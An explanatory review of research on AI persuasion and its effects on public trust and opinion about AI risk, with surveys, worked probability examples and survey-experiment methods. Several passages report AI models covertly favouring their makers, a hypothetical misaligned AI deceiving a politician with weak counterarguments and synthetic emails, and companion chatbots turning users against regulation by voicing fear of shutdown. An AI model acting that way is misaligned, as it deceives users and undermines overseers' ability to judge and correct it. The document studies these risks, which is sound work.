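# Effects of AI Persuasion on Public Trust and Opinion About AI Risk

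## What AI persuasion is and how it could affect opinion about AI risk

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, feel or do by communicating with them. Current research deals mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can converse on almost any subject. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early survey of the field, also includes an older form of machine influence, the recommendation systems that decide which videos and posts a user sees. A chatbot can also answer a person's objections, and it can do this with millions of people at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI can now persuade people more effectively than professionals can in written conversation.

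AI risk is the possibility of large-scale harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction or a loss of human control. Safety measures are laws, standards or limits meant to reduce that risk, such as compulsory testing, incident reports or a pause in development. Few people can check for themselves whether a future system would escape control, so their opinions rest largely on argument and on trust in whoever is arguing. This is a reason to study how inexpensive, skilled persuasion by AI would affect those opinions. However, most experiments on AI persuasion have dealt with other subjects, such as elections, health and conspiracy theories, and it is unclear whether their results apply to AI risk.

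### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, to mean giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, prefer the broad sense, partly because a model instructed to change someone's mind will probably mix sound argument with trickery, and there may be no clear boundary between the two.

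Suppose a state legislature is debating a bill that would make developers test their most powerful models for dangerous abilities and report serious incidents. A group that supports the bill puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot tells a visitor who runs it, explains what the bill requires, describes real incidents that the reporting rule would cover, and acknowledges that compliance costs money. If the visitor comes to support the bill, she can say why, and she could have weighed the same reasons and stayed opposed. This is persuasion without manipulation. The chatbot would be manipulating her if it invented an incident, posed as a neutral study aid, or learned that she has a small child and kept steering the conversation back to harm to the child. A chatbot run by the bill's opponents would be just as manipulative if it invented job losses. Jones and Bergen's example of where the line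 blurs is the selective use of facts, as when a chatbot tells her only true things but leaves out everything that counts against its side.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes harm in the process, meaning damage to a person's ability to reason, from harm in the outcome. A visitor who backs a good bill because of an invented incident has suffered harm in the process even if the law benefits her. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that honest argument can also lead to harmful outcomes when people lack important information. Across nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their beliefs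 or behavior. Those conversations covered public policy, finance and health, so the result may not apply to AI risk.

A language model first learns to predict text by training on hundreds of billions of words or more, including much that people wrote to persuade each other. Its developer then shapes how it behaves through post-training, for instance by rewarding some replies over others. Rewarding replies that change readers' minds should make the model more persuasive. Whoever deploys the model then adds instructions, often in a system prompt that users normally do not see. Changing this prompt can make the same model argue for or against a testing law. Akbulut and colleagues used system prompts to give their model a covert goal. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative cues, and in another they told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.

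AI systems can change what people believe about AI without anyone intending it. *Artificial Influence* counts any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs as persuasion. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google asked in 2022 to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that the model was sentient, although Google had never wanted it to suggest that.

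### Belief, policy support and trust

Persuasion can change at least three parts of opinion about AI risk: beliefs about how likely large-scale harm is and how bad it would be, support for or opposition to particular safety measures, and trust in AI systems, AI companies, experts, news media and government. Trust here means willingness to rely on someone or something one cannot fully check. The different kinds of trust should be considered separately, because someone may rely on a chatbot to summarize a bill without trusting its maker. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) describes earlier work that contrasts trust in a technology, which depends on how well it performs, with trust in the institutions behind it, which depends on their perceived intentions.

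Belief in AI risk and support for regulation tend to go together. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries and found more support for regulation among those who saw AI as a high risk. They asked whether AI is more of a risk than an opportunity, which is a much broader concern than extinction. But people can believe AI is dangerous without making it a political priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a mid-2026 poll of American voters in which 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues.

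Surveys disagree about how trust relates to support for AI regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025), which used American data from 2023, found more support for regulation among people who trusted the government and less among people who trusted AI companies or AI systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in technology firms or government and agreement that AI requires regulation. Differences in the questions may explain much of the gap, since Bullock and colleagues asked about slowing development and banning some systems, which goes well beyond agreeing that rules are needed. When Lundgren and Tallberg asked people to choose between government and company authority, those with low trust in the companies leaned further toward government. Distrust of companies may affect how strict people want the rules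 to be and who they want in charge more than whether they want rules at all.

People can also want more regulation from a government they distrust. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 2,980 Americans in which 76% said the government does too little to regulate AI. When asked about data centers, 71% said they did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest, and 59% said the same of the national government. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) cites older research on regulation in general, which suggests that people prefer government rules when they trust the government more than they trust major companies. The poll is consistent with that research, but like the other surveys it records an association, so it cannot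 show that an argument that lowered trust in the companies would raise support for a law.

People can trust AI and still believe it poses risks. *Beyond Risk Reduction* (Ding, Wu and Wang, 2026) surveyed 10,294 Chinese adults and found that those with a generally trusting stance toward AI saw both more benefits and more risks in it, while those who thought AI benevolent saw fewer risks.

An episode from September 2026 shows how belief in the danger, support for regulation and trust can move in opposite directions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives." Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team there, backed him publicly and put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). One reader might conclude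 that the companies cannot be trusted and want a law. Another might distrust the experts, suspect a sales pitch, and believe in the danger less than before. Ioan Marc Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the British campaign Pull The Plug, dismissed the warnings as hype that flatters the product, and worried that they hide everyday harms such as copyright theft. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies themselves. A reader convinced by these writers might think extinction less likely and still want tighter rules on the companies.

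Distrust of experts might lower belief in AI risk, but this is a hypothetical example rather than a finding. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* shows that Americans view AI scientists less favorably than scientists in general, but not whether they discount the scientists' warnings for that reason.

### Four routes from AI persuasion to opinion about AI

AI persuasion could affect public opinion about AI risk in four ways. People can use AI to argue about AI. A chatbot's ordinary answers about AI can favor one side. Large amounts of AI-generated argument can change how people treat all arguments. And news that AI is persuasive can give people a reason to fear it.

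The most direct way for AI persuasion to affect opinion about AI risk is for someone to use AI to argue about it. A campaign could set up a chatbot to argue for a pause, or to argue that talk of extinction is science fiction. The persuasion could be overt, in a conversation openly devoted to the issue, or covert, with arguments slipped into conversations about other things without telling the user. On other political subjects, overt conversations moved attitudes by about 10 points on a 100-point scale in the large British study that Simon describes, while covert persuasion had little effect over eight weeks in a 2026 study (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). A voter has to start talking to a campaign's chatbot before it can persuade them, and Simon thinks getting people's attention is the hard part and persuading them is the easy part.

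Attention is less of an obstacle when people bring their own questions to a chatbot. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk doubts that the models' figure is an independent judgment, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or similar sources, and warns that the models may convey a consensus that humans do not share. Users who accepted the answer would raise their estimate if they had thought the danger negligible and lower it if they had put it at even odds.

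On other questions, models favor AI or its makers. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models usually rank AI first when they include it in advice on careers, study or investment. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised models' salary predictions by about 10%. For *Value Leakage* (2026), Betley, Treutlein and colleagues asked models how likely the AI bubble was to burst. Anthropic's Claude gave a lower probability to a user considering investing in Anthropic than to one considering OpenAI, and usually didn't disclose the influence. OpenAI's GPT models showed no such bias, and Google's Gemini leaned slightly against Google.

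In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, and compared how favorably each company's models treated their maker and the other companies. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their makers, while those from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no sign of this bias. The gap was 0.15 for xAI and 0.04 for OpenAI, on a scale where 1 would mean entirely favorable to the maker and entirely unfavorable to the rest. In one exchange, a DeepSeek model reads that OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and answers that the allegation is not a valid reason to regulate DeepSeek more. OpenAI's published rules forbid its models to steer users toward an agenda. It is unclear from the experiment whether the companies trained this loyalty in, deliberately or by accident, or the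 models developed it on their own.

Kauk's result and these others suggest that the same chatbot could make a user more worried about extinction but also more favorable toward the company that built it. But all four studies measured what models write, not whether it changed readers' opinions.

AI could influence opinion through sheer volume, even if no single argument is persuasive. A language model writes quickly and cheaply, so one person can produce what looks like letters from thousands of people. If a legislator receives 5,000 letters about an AI testing bill, the number is therefore weaker evidence of public opinion than it once was. *Artificial Influence* raises the concern that people who overestimate how popular a view is will drift toward it, and gives the example of paid or organized posters who make a government look well liked. Once people suspect that some messages are fake,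 they may also discount sincere letters and real expert warnings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists a loss of public trust in information systems among the possible harms, though it is disputed whether cheap persuasion would erode trust in this way.

News about AI persuasion can affect people who have never argued with a chatbot. Simon writes that results on AI's persuasive skill have prompted excitement and fear, including visions of machines that no human could resist. Such a machine would itself be an AI risk, as well as a tool for arguing about AI risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that manipulation could help an AI system evade human oversight. News that an AI changed people's minds about immigration or taxes could therefore make readers more afraid of AI, and news that it failed to do so could reassure them. Simon observes that persuasion results have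 prompted fear but does not measure it.

### Who might push opinion, and which way

AI companies have reasons both to calm the public and to alarm it. Strict rules cost them money, which is a reason to reassure people, but talk of AI's enormous power may impress investors. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), critics hear warnings from firms that are racing to build the technology as hypocrisy or fear-based marketing. The warnings may also be sincere, as Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) acknowledges. It also points out that frightened voters might demand regulation that a company would rather avoid.

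AI safety groups want more people to take existential risk from AI seriously. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard in which a human speaker argued that people should, and advocates could use a chatbot to make the same argument. Campaigners who care more about present-day harms may want the public to hear less about extinction.

A government that hopes to lead in AI could want its own public to be relaxed about AI risk and a rival's public to be alarmed. Another might want its voters worried enough to accept limits on AI. Regulation could also give states an advantage, since *Artificial Influence* suggests that banning companies from using persuasive AI might shift persuasive power toward governments and criminals. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* raises the possibility that influence will concentrate among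 powerful actors who already spend heavily on it.

A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could benefit if the public trusted it and saw no need for oversight. Betley and colleagues mention that models with pro-AI values could shift human attitudes in ways that reduce safety. Finke and Casper list such a self-serving goal among the possible causes of the loyalty they measured, but they have no evidence that favors it over more ordinary explanations.

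## Arguments that cheap persuasion erodes trust, and that people adapt

Some writers expect cheap, skilled persuasion to leave people unsure whom or what to believe. Others reply that people are hard to fool, and that societies have already coped with printing, radio and photo editing. A few of these arguments deal with AI policy directly. Most concern politics or misinformation in general and apply to AI risk only by inference.

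### Persuasion tools and collective judgment

Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues from four premises:

1. Persuasion is easy to train for, because developers can ask people right after a conversation what they now think and reward the model accordingly.
2. Advertisers, governments and ideological groups would pay for the results.
3. Ideologies that press their followers to convert others tend to grow. What holds them back is that followers pass ideas on imperfectly and that false ideas run into facts. Persuasive AI would weaken both checks.
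4. People who fear manipulation by a rival's AI will keep themselves and their children away from outside ideas.

Barnes concludes that groups would become more isolated and less able to cooperate, and that society would handle dangerous technologies worse. AI is one of those technologies, so this is partly a claim about AI risk. Even a modest decline in public reasoning would matter if it came while governments were deciding how to handle advanced AI.

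In one of Barnes's scenarios, a government threatens to regulate companion chatbots, and the companies use the chatbots to turn the public against the rules. Users come to feel sorry for a companion that "is afraid of getting modified or shut down."

Barnes roughly estimated the chance that each of three persuasive AI tools would be technically possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 30% chance to a companion with as much influence as a charismatic, opinionated partner, 30% to an assistant that people trust to filter their news, and 15% to an AI that about half of users would come to trust above all other sources, despite a warning that it might lie. Barnes called these numbers "very made-up" and thought the overall threat from such tools was perhaps a tenth as large as the threat of AI systems seizing power.

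Barnes also gives the main reply, which is that evolution should have left few simple tricks a stranger can use to manipulate us in a short conversation, because our ancestors gained by manipulating others and lost by being easy to manipulate. The political evidence in 2021 fitted this, as canvassing had small effects and only about 5% of Americans switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017. But Barnes suspected that a shortage of personal attention explained much of this, and AI removes that shortage.

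More recent evidence weakens the evolutionary reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who first opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. That result is about persuasion in general, and it does not show whether people later act differently. Barnes also warns that people may not believe what they profess after a conversation.

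*Artificial Influence* is more concerned with who would control persuasion. If anyone can buy it from a commercial provider, money, personal data and AI expertise will matter more, and campaigns will need fewer volunteers. If most persuasive power sits in machines, people's beliefs could depend on the few who run them, or on the machines' own incentives. The paper adds that AI could quickly invent elaborate ways to explain away any fact that contradicts a false belief, so whether a belief is true would have less effect on how far it spreads.

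The same paper lists reasons AI might persuade poorly. AI has no body and no first-hand experience, and people often distrust a new technology, especially when they distrust whoever controls it. Many Americans distrust big technology companies, which should limit what an AI company could achieve with a chatbot that openly argued against regulation. But this limit disappears if users do not know whom the chatbot works for.

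### Trust earned through good advice

A forum post, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), argues that a very capable AI that wanted people to believe something false could convince most of them, if the claim was believable, without any unusual gift for rhetoric. Its influence would come from people's reliance on it rather than from anything like a sales pitch. In the post's scenario, politicians and their staff trust the AI's advice because its past advice has been good, which is a sensible reason to trust it. The AI also summarizes documents for them and decides what they see first. Anyone who stops to check everything falls behind rivals who don't.

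In the post's main example, the AI tells a politician that a longtime adviser is secretly undermining her. A think tank report made with AI and emails from constituents, some of them synthetic, seem to confirm this. When she asks for counterarguments, the AI gives her the weakest ones available. She remembers that she once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill and that the state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, so she believes the AI.

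The author does not apply this to public opinion about AI risk, but it is easy to extend. Officials who ask an AI assistant to summarize the evidence on AI safety are relying on it for a judgment about systems like itself.

A commenter on the post replies that AIs would be much like human technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their field and have political biases, and that democracies have survived such advisers. The commenter also doubts that developers would put no limits on what their models say about the biggest questions, such as whether AIs are misaligned. The author answers that human advisers reached few decision makers, and that those decision makers still did most of the important thinking themselves. The commenter then grants that officials would be tempted to defer to much smarter systems on every question of strategy, but sees this as a problem of deference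 rather than persuasion.

A rule against manipulative wording would do little about officials who have stopped checking what AI models tell them. If developers control what their models say about misalignment, they could stop a rogue system from reassuring the government, but they would also be able to shape what officials hear about the safety of their own products.

### What a wave of letters tells a legislator

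Cheap persuasion can also damage trust when it changes nobody's mind, because it can lower the signal value of messages, which is how much a receiver can learn from a message about what is true or what people want.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A legislator thinks there is a 20% chance that many of her constituents care about AI safety. If they do, she expects an 80% chance of a wave of letters. If they do not, she expects a 10% chance, because a small group might organize one. The probability that many constituents care and a wave arrives is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability that a wave arrives without much concern is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. If a wave arrives, the chance that many constituents care therefore rises to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or 67%.

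Then AI makes letters almost free. The probability of a wave of letters rises slightly if many people care, to 0.9, and much more if few do, to 0.6. The same calculation now gives 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or a 27% chance that many people care. The letters could be identical to the ones that would have convinced her before, but the ratio between the two probabilities has fallen from 8 to 1.5.

However, she still learns almost as much from an empty mailbox as she used to. With the old probabilities, receiving no letters would have lowered her estimate from 20% to about 5%, and with the new ones it lowers it to about 6%. Advocates therefore have to keep sending letters to avoid looking unpopular, even though letters now raise her estimate much less than before.

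Verified identity can restore most of the signal. Suppose the legislature confirms that each sender is a real constituent and counts one letter per person. Some sincere people will not bother with the extra step, so the probability of a wave if many care drops to 0.7. Faking a wave is hard again, so the probability of one without wide concern returns to 0.1. A wave now raises her estimate to 64%. But checking identity limits only the number of senders and does not restore the effort a letter used to take. If a campaign's AI drafts the text and constituents merely click to approve it, the probability of a wave without wide concern might be 0.3, and her estimate would reach only 37%. She would do better to give more weight to actions that still take people time, such as visiting her office.

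Making writing easier can hurt honest senders too, as a model in *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) shows. Writing a strong recommendation takes a professor effort worth 4, and she gains 6 if a typical student is hired and 10 if a strong one is. If employers always acted on strong letters, she would write them for everyone. In equilibrium, employers act on them two-thirds of the time, the rate at which exaggerating for a typical student breaks even (6 × 2/3 = 4). When AI cuts the effort to 1, the break-even rate drops to one-sixth. Employers hire fewer students, and the professor's expected gain, net of effort, falls from 4/3 to 1/3 because she cannot commit to writing without AI. A scientist who sends a legislator a careful warning about AI may be in the same position.

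There is evidence from the job market, though not from politics, that people make worse choices when written appeals become less informative. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, used data from Freelancer.com, a site where workers apply for short jobs, to estimate how much written applications had revealed about ability before language models. They then simulated a market in which applications revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. If political letters work the same way, causes with wide support will lose influence to causes with little support.

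All of this assumes that receivers know how little effort writing now takes. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) likewise theorizes that signals deserve less belief when they take less effort, but reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their messages, despite the wide use of AI. A legislator who had not noticed the change would still raise her estimate to 67% when 27% was correct, so easily written letters could mislead her at first and lose her trust later.

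### Doubt as an excuse and as a defense

The law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) described in *Deep Fakes* how liars can benefit from public awareness of fakes. When people learn that software can fabricate convincing video and audio, they become more likely to doubt all recordings, including genuine ones. Someone caught on a genuine recording can then call it a fake and be believed. They named this benefit the liar's dividend and pointed out that it grows as the public becomes better educated about fakes.

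They did not discuss AI companies, but their argument easily applies to them. Suppose a whistleblower releases a real recording of executives planning to hide a failed safety test, and the company says that AI generated it. Listeners who know what current systems can do have good reason to hesitate before trusting the recording.

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, reply that dismissing real recordings as fake does not depend on new technology. Donald Trump had already questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape by 2017. They accept limited evidence that the tactic works for politicians, but think that partisanship and existing trust in the speaker matter more than whether a fake is technically plausible. On that view, a distrusted AI company would gain little by denying a recording.

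Chesney and Citron's article describes a 2018 doctored image that showed Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, tearing up the US Constitution. Journalists could debunk it quickly because they were following the story closely and the original, in which she tears up a shooting target, was already in wide circulation. Many people believed the fake anyway. It would be harder to tell whether a recording from inside an AI laboratory was real, because there would be no public original to compare it with. Systems that certify where a recording came from could help, but Chesney and Citron expected them to do little until the major platforms adopted them.

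Doubt can also be a reasonable defense. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around planetary catastrophes. The book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He stopped going back and forth after he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing but contradicted one another. He decided that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and would accept what professors of archaeology believed.

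Alexander justifies this with the same reasoning as the legislator. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, the ratio between the two probabilities is 1, and hearing a convincing argument should not change what someone believes. He thinks most people are right to treat clever arguments for strange conclusions this way, since otherwise any skilled talker could convince them of anything. AI would make skilled arguments available for every conclusion, so his reasoning would apply to many more subjects.

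The case that AI could cause human extinction is a clever argument for a strange conclusion. Someone who follows Alexander's policy might admit that she cannot answer it and still not change her mind. She would respond the same way to an AI-written proof that extinction is impossible, so she would keep whatever belief she started with. Deferring to experts helps less here than in archaeology, because AI researchers disagree widely about the odds of extinction.

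Alexander acknowledges that this helplessness has a drawback. People who never learn it are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but he thinks they are also the only ones who can discover that a basic, unquestioned belief is wrong. If the common assumption that AI will remain under control is wrong, a public that ignores all strange arguments would be slow to find out.

### The case that people adapt

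The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks that people reject true information more often than they accept false information. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that mass persuasion is difficult because people have mechanisms of "open vigilance" that check a claim's source and content. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave an evolutionary argument that communication lasts only if senders and receivers both benefit on average. If listening had mostly harmed our ancestors, they would have evolved to stop listening, much as cave animals lose their sight. Humans rely on one another's messages far more than other apes do, so they must be fairly good at telling useful ones from harmful ones.

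Some of Mercier's examples come from animals. Certain gazelles jump on the spot when they see wild dogs. A sick or injured gazelle could not do this, so the jump shows the dogs that a chase would probably fail. A signal that is hard to fake works even between enemies. Mercier's account suggests that if AI makes one kind of message unreliable, people will ignore it and look for signals that are harder to fake.

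Those who fear lost trust and those who expect adaptation are partly describing the same event, as when the legislator lowers her estimate from 67% to 27%. Her skepticism protects her from a fake campaign, but it also leads her to dismiss a real one. The two sides disagree about whether something better, such as verified letters, will arrive soon enough to replace what she has stopped believing.

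Simon, Altay and Mercier add reasons to think that false stories will not spread much further just because AI makes them easier to produce. Misinformation was already abundant and free, yet the average internet user saw little of it. Most of it was consumed by a small, active group who sought it out because they distrusted institutions or were strongly partisan. Attention is finite, so producing more stories does not mean people will read more. AI can improve reliable news as well. Because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. They also point out that journalism and other institutions adapted to photography and film.

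They limit these claims mainly to wealthy democracies. Their argument also predates the large experiments on AI conversation, and they set aside chatbots that build relationships with people as too speculative to discuss. It is also about false content, whereas a campaign about AI risk could persuade people with carefully selected truths. *Book Review: Not Born Yesterday*, on the site Traditions of Conflict, raises a broader objection. The reviewer agrees that people are discerning, but doubts that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

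Mercier's own account gives a reason to expect chatbots to persuade people better than advertisements do. He says people are stubborn when strangers bombard them with claims and they cannot argue back, but readily change their minds in conversation when someone gives them a good argument. A chatbot lets them argue back, so its success in converting opponents could mean that people's vigilance is working and the arguments are good. But Mercier's laboratory evidence comes from logic and mathematics problems whose answers can be proved on the spot, and forecasts about AI cannot be proved that way.

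Trusted sources might become more valuable as other signals become less reliable. If a legislator can no longer learn much from letters, a poll by an organization she trusts is more useful to her, and she has a reason to pay for one. The same could happen to a newspaper or a scientific academy with a good record. Relying on trusted sources works well for measuring public concern about AI but less well for judging the danger, because a source earns trust by being right about things people can check later, and no one has a record of being right about human extinction. A source also has to be acceptable to both sides, which for many Americans rules out the national government.

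AI could also do some of the checking. *Artificial Influence* suggests training one system to spot deceptive language from another and alert the user, and Barnes proposes filters that separate informative content from manipulative content. Such a tool could quickly establish whether an accident in a campaign advertisement really happened. It would be less reliable when judging its own maker's conduct, since Finke and Casper found that models from several companies favored their makers. Barnes worries that even a careful attempt to make AI truthful could lock in our present biases and assumptions. *Artificial Influence* concludes that none of the defenses it considers is airtight.

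### Whether opposing persuaders cancel out

Both sides of a dispute can use AI, so their efforts might cancel out. The side telling the truth might even have an advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. The paper presents this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

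*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compared debate with advice from a single AI and found that debate helped human judges correct themselves. In the debates, one model defended a true statement and another a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words, and both wrote at the same time because earlier work suggested that judges favor whoever speaks second. In the other condition, the judge exchanged messages with one AI, which argued for the true statement in some runs and the false one in others.

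Public argument about AI risk differs from these debates. In the second study, the researchers knew which statement was true. The judges also heard both sides at equal length, which rarely happens in politics. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two campaigns have equally good chatbots, and each wins over one user in 20. If the industry's chatbot reaches a million people and the safety group's reaches 100,000, the industry gains 50,000 supporters and the safety group gains 5,000. There could be a further imbalance if models argue best for positions they already favor. Trabelsi and colleagues found that models tend to favor AI in their advice, so they might argue less persuasively for a pause.

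Even if opposing arguments cancelled out perfectly, they might still damage trust. A person who hears two excellent arguments for opposite conclusions may decide, as Alexander did, that excellent arguments prove nothing. The 2026 forum post describes a hypothetical official who watches two AIs dispute each other's claims. She might come to distrust all AIs, rely even more on one of them, or dismiss the episode as an ordinary error. The author does not think she is likely to become immune to persuasion.

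*Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) uses a formal model to suggest that cheap persuasion can also make majorities fragile when two rivals have access to it. In the model, a ruling group, or "elite", wants one of two policies, and its preference can change with circumstances. It needs majority support, which it can win by shifting public opinion, and large shifts cost disproportionately more than small ones.

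Suppose 75% of the public supports a law that requires AI testing, but the government wants to drop it. Dropping the law is worth 1 to the government, and shifting opinion costs *k* times the square of the shift. (Kunievsky's simulations use this cost function, but the numbers here are illustrative.) In the model, the government can choose either policy when opinion is evenly split, so it needs to lower support by 25 points. If *k* is 20, this costs 20 × 0.25² = 1.25, which is more than dropping the law is worth. If AI halves *k* to 10, the cost falls to 0.625, so the government shifts opinion and drops the law.

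A government that likes the law may also have a reason to weaken public support for it. It might want to drop the law later, and it would then have to persuade fewer people if support were at 55% than if it were at 75%. Kunievsky proves that a single elite never gains by moving opinion further from an even split, and that it moves opinion toward an even split in larger steps as persuasion gets cheaper.

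When two opposed elites take turns in power, an even split is risky because the rival can easily take advantage of it, so each elite may prefer to build a majority too large for the other to overturn. In the simplest version, where each has one turn, the numbers above would make the testing law safe with 72% support when *k* is 20, and with 82% when *k* is 10. Once *k* falls below 4, the rival can overturn even unanimous support. In Kunievsky's simulations over many turns, broad agreement can also last when persuasion is expensive, but cheap persuasion leads to an even split.

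The model assumes that persuasion works and that people never learn to discount it, which Mercier disputes. If he is right, *k* will not fall far. In the model, only the elite in power can persuade at any moment, and whether its claims are true makes no difference. "Polarization" here means that opinion is evenly divided, not that the two halves dislike each other. The model does not cover trust, but it gives a reason to doubt that equal access to persuasive AI would leave public support for AI laws unchanged.

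### General distrust and support for safety measures

If people came to distrust all argument, they would discount both warnings about AI and reassurances. The side they had trusted more would lose more influence. For example, a voter might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. She thinks scientists are four times as likely to issue a warning if the danger is real as if it is not, and that companies are half as likely to offer a reassurance if it is real. Hearing both raises her estimate to about 18%. If she stops believing both, it returns to 10%. Had she found the companies as informative as the scientists, the two messages would have canceled out, and losing trust in both would not have changed her estimate.

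Distrust would probably hurt the case for safety measures more than the case against them. Campaigners for seat belts or clean air could point to crashes and smog, but much of the case for limiting advanced AI rests on what experts say about events that have not happened. Someone who dismisses all such testimony may find no evidence convincing until the harm occurs. Companies can also make their case to officials in private, where they depend less on public trust. Simon, Altay and Mercier caution that excessive warnings about AI's effects on democracy may themselves reduce trust in accurate news and the institutions that produce it.

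On the other hand, people would also come to distrust AI companies. In the survey by Bullock and colleagues, people who distrusted AI companies tended to support regulation more, and people who distrusted government tended to support it less, so a general loss of trust could raise or lower support. The direction may depend on who people think has to prove their case. People who want a new technology shown to be safe before its release will favor limits when they stop believing the companies, while people who want proof of harm before a new law will oppose limits when they stop believing the experts.

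General distrust would probably reduce support for a pause more than support for testing or incident reports. People usually have to accept a forecast to support a pause. A law on incident reports produces records that outsiders can examine, which gives voters who believe neither the scientists nor the companies a reason to support it. A survey could test this by checking whether people who distrust everyone prefer compulsory incident reports to a pause by a wider margin than people who trust experts do.

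## How studies measure a change of opinion

A survey records what people think about AI risk at one moment. To find out whether a conversation changed their minds, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly choose who receives the persuasion. The examples here cover subjects such as immigration, a basic income and rules for chatbots. None covers an AI catastrophe, but the same methods work for opinions about AI risk.

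### The standard survey experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested language models on 76,977 British adults. Their experiments followed the usual steps:

1. They recruited participants on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and turned away anyone who failed a writing test. This keeps out people who cannot or will not hold a written conversation. The sample still contains only people who sign up for paid surveys.
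2. Participants rated their agreement with statements about a political issue on a scale from 0 to 100. The first rating shows where each person started, so researchers can check whether supporters and opponents respond differently.
3. A computer assigned people at random to a treatment group or a control group. The groups should then be alike on average in age, politics, trust in AI and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about.
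4. The treatment group talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them, for between two and ten turns. The control group had no persuasive conversation.
5. Everyone rated the same statements again. A change in wording could have changed the answers by itself.
6. The researchers subtracted the control group's average final rating from the treatment group's. This removes changes that would have happened anyway, because of the news or because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time.
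7. In one of the experiments, they asked again a month later to see how much of the effect remained.

Many studies give the control group a placebo conversation about an unrelated topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, the control group chatted about autumn before giving their final answers. A placebo matters more when the subject is AI, because a pleasant chat with a chatbot about any topic might make someone less afraid of AI.

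A single question can also mislead if people read it in different ways. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues) averaged three questions about immigration in one experiment and three about school teaching in another. It also asked whether people would vote for a candidate who held the position the AI had argued for, and whether they respected those who disagreed with them. Attitudes and voting intentions usually moved toward the AI's position, but respect for opponents changed by a smaller amount and less consistently. A study of AI risk would similarly need separate questions about the danger, particular laws and trust.

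### Calculating the size of an effect

Suppose an experiment tests a chatbot that argues for an AI testing bill. Average support rises from 40 to 52 in the treatment group and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The basic measure is the difference in means:

effect = treatment group's final average − control group's final average = 52 − 42 = 10 points

Looking at the treatment group alone would have given 12 points and credited the chatbot with two points of change that happened without it.

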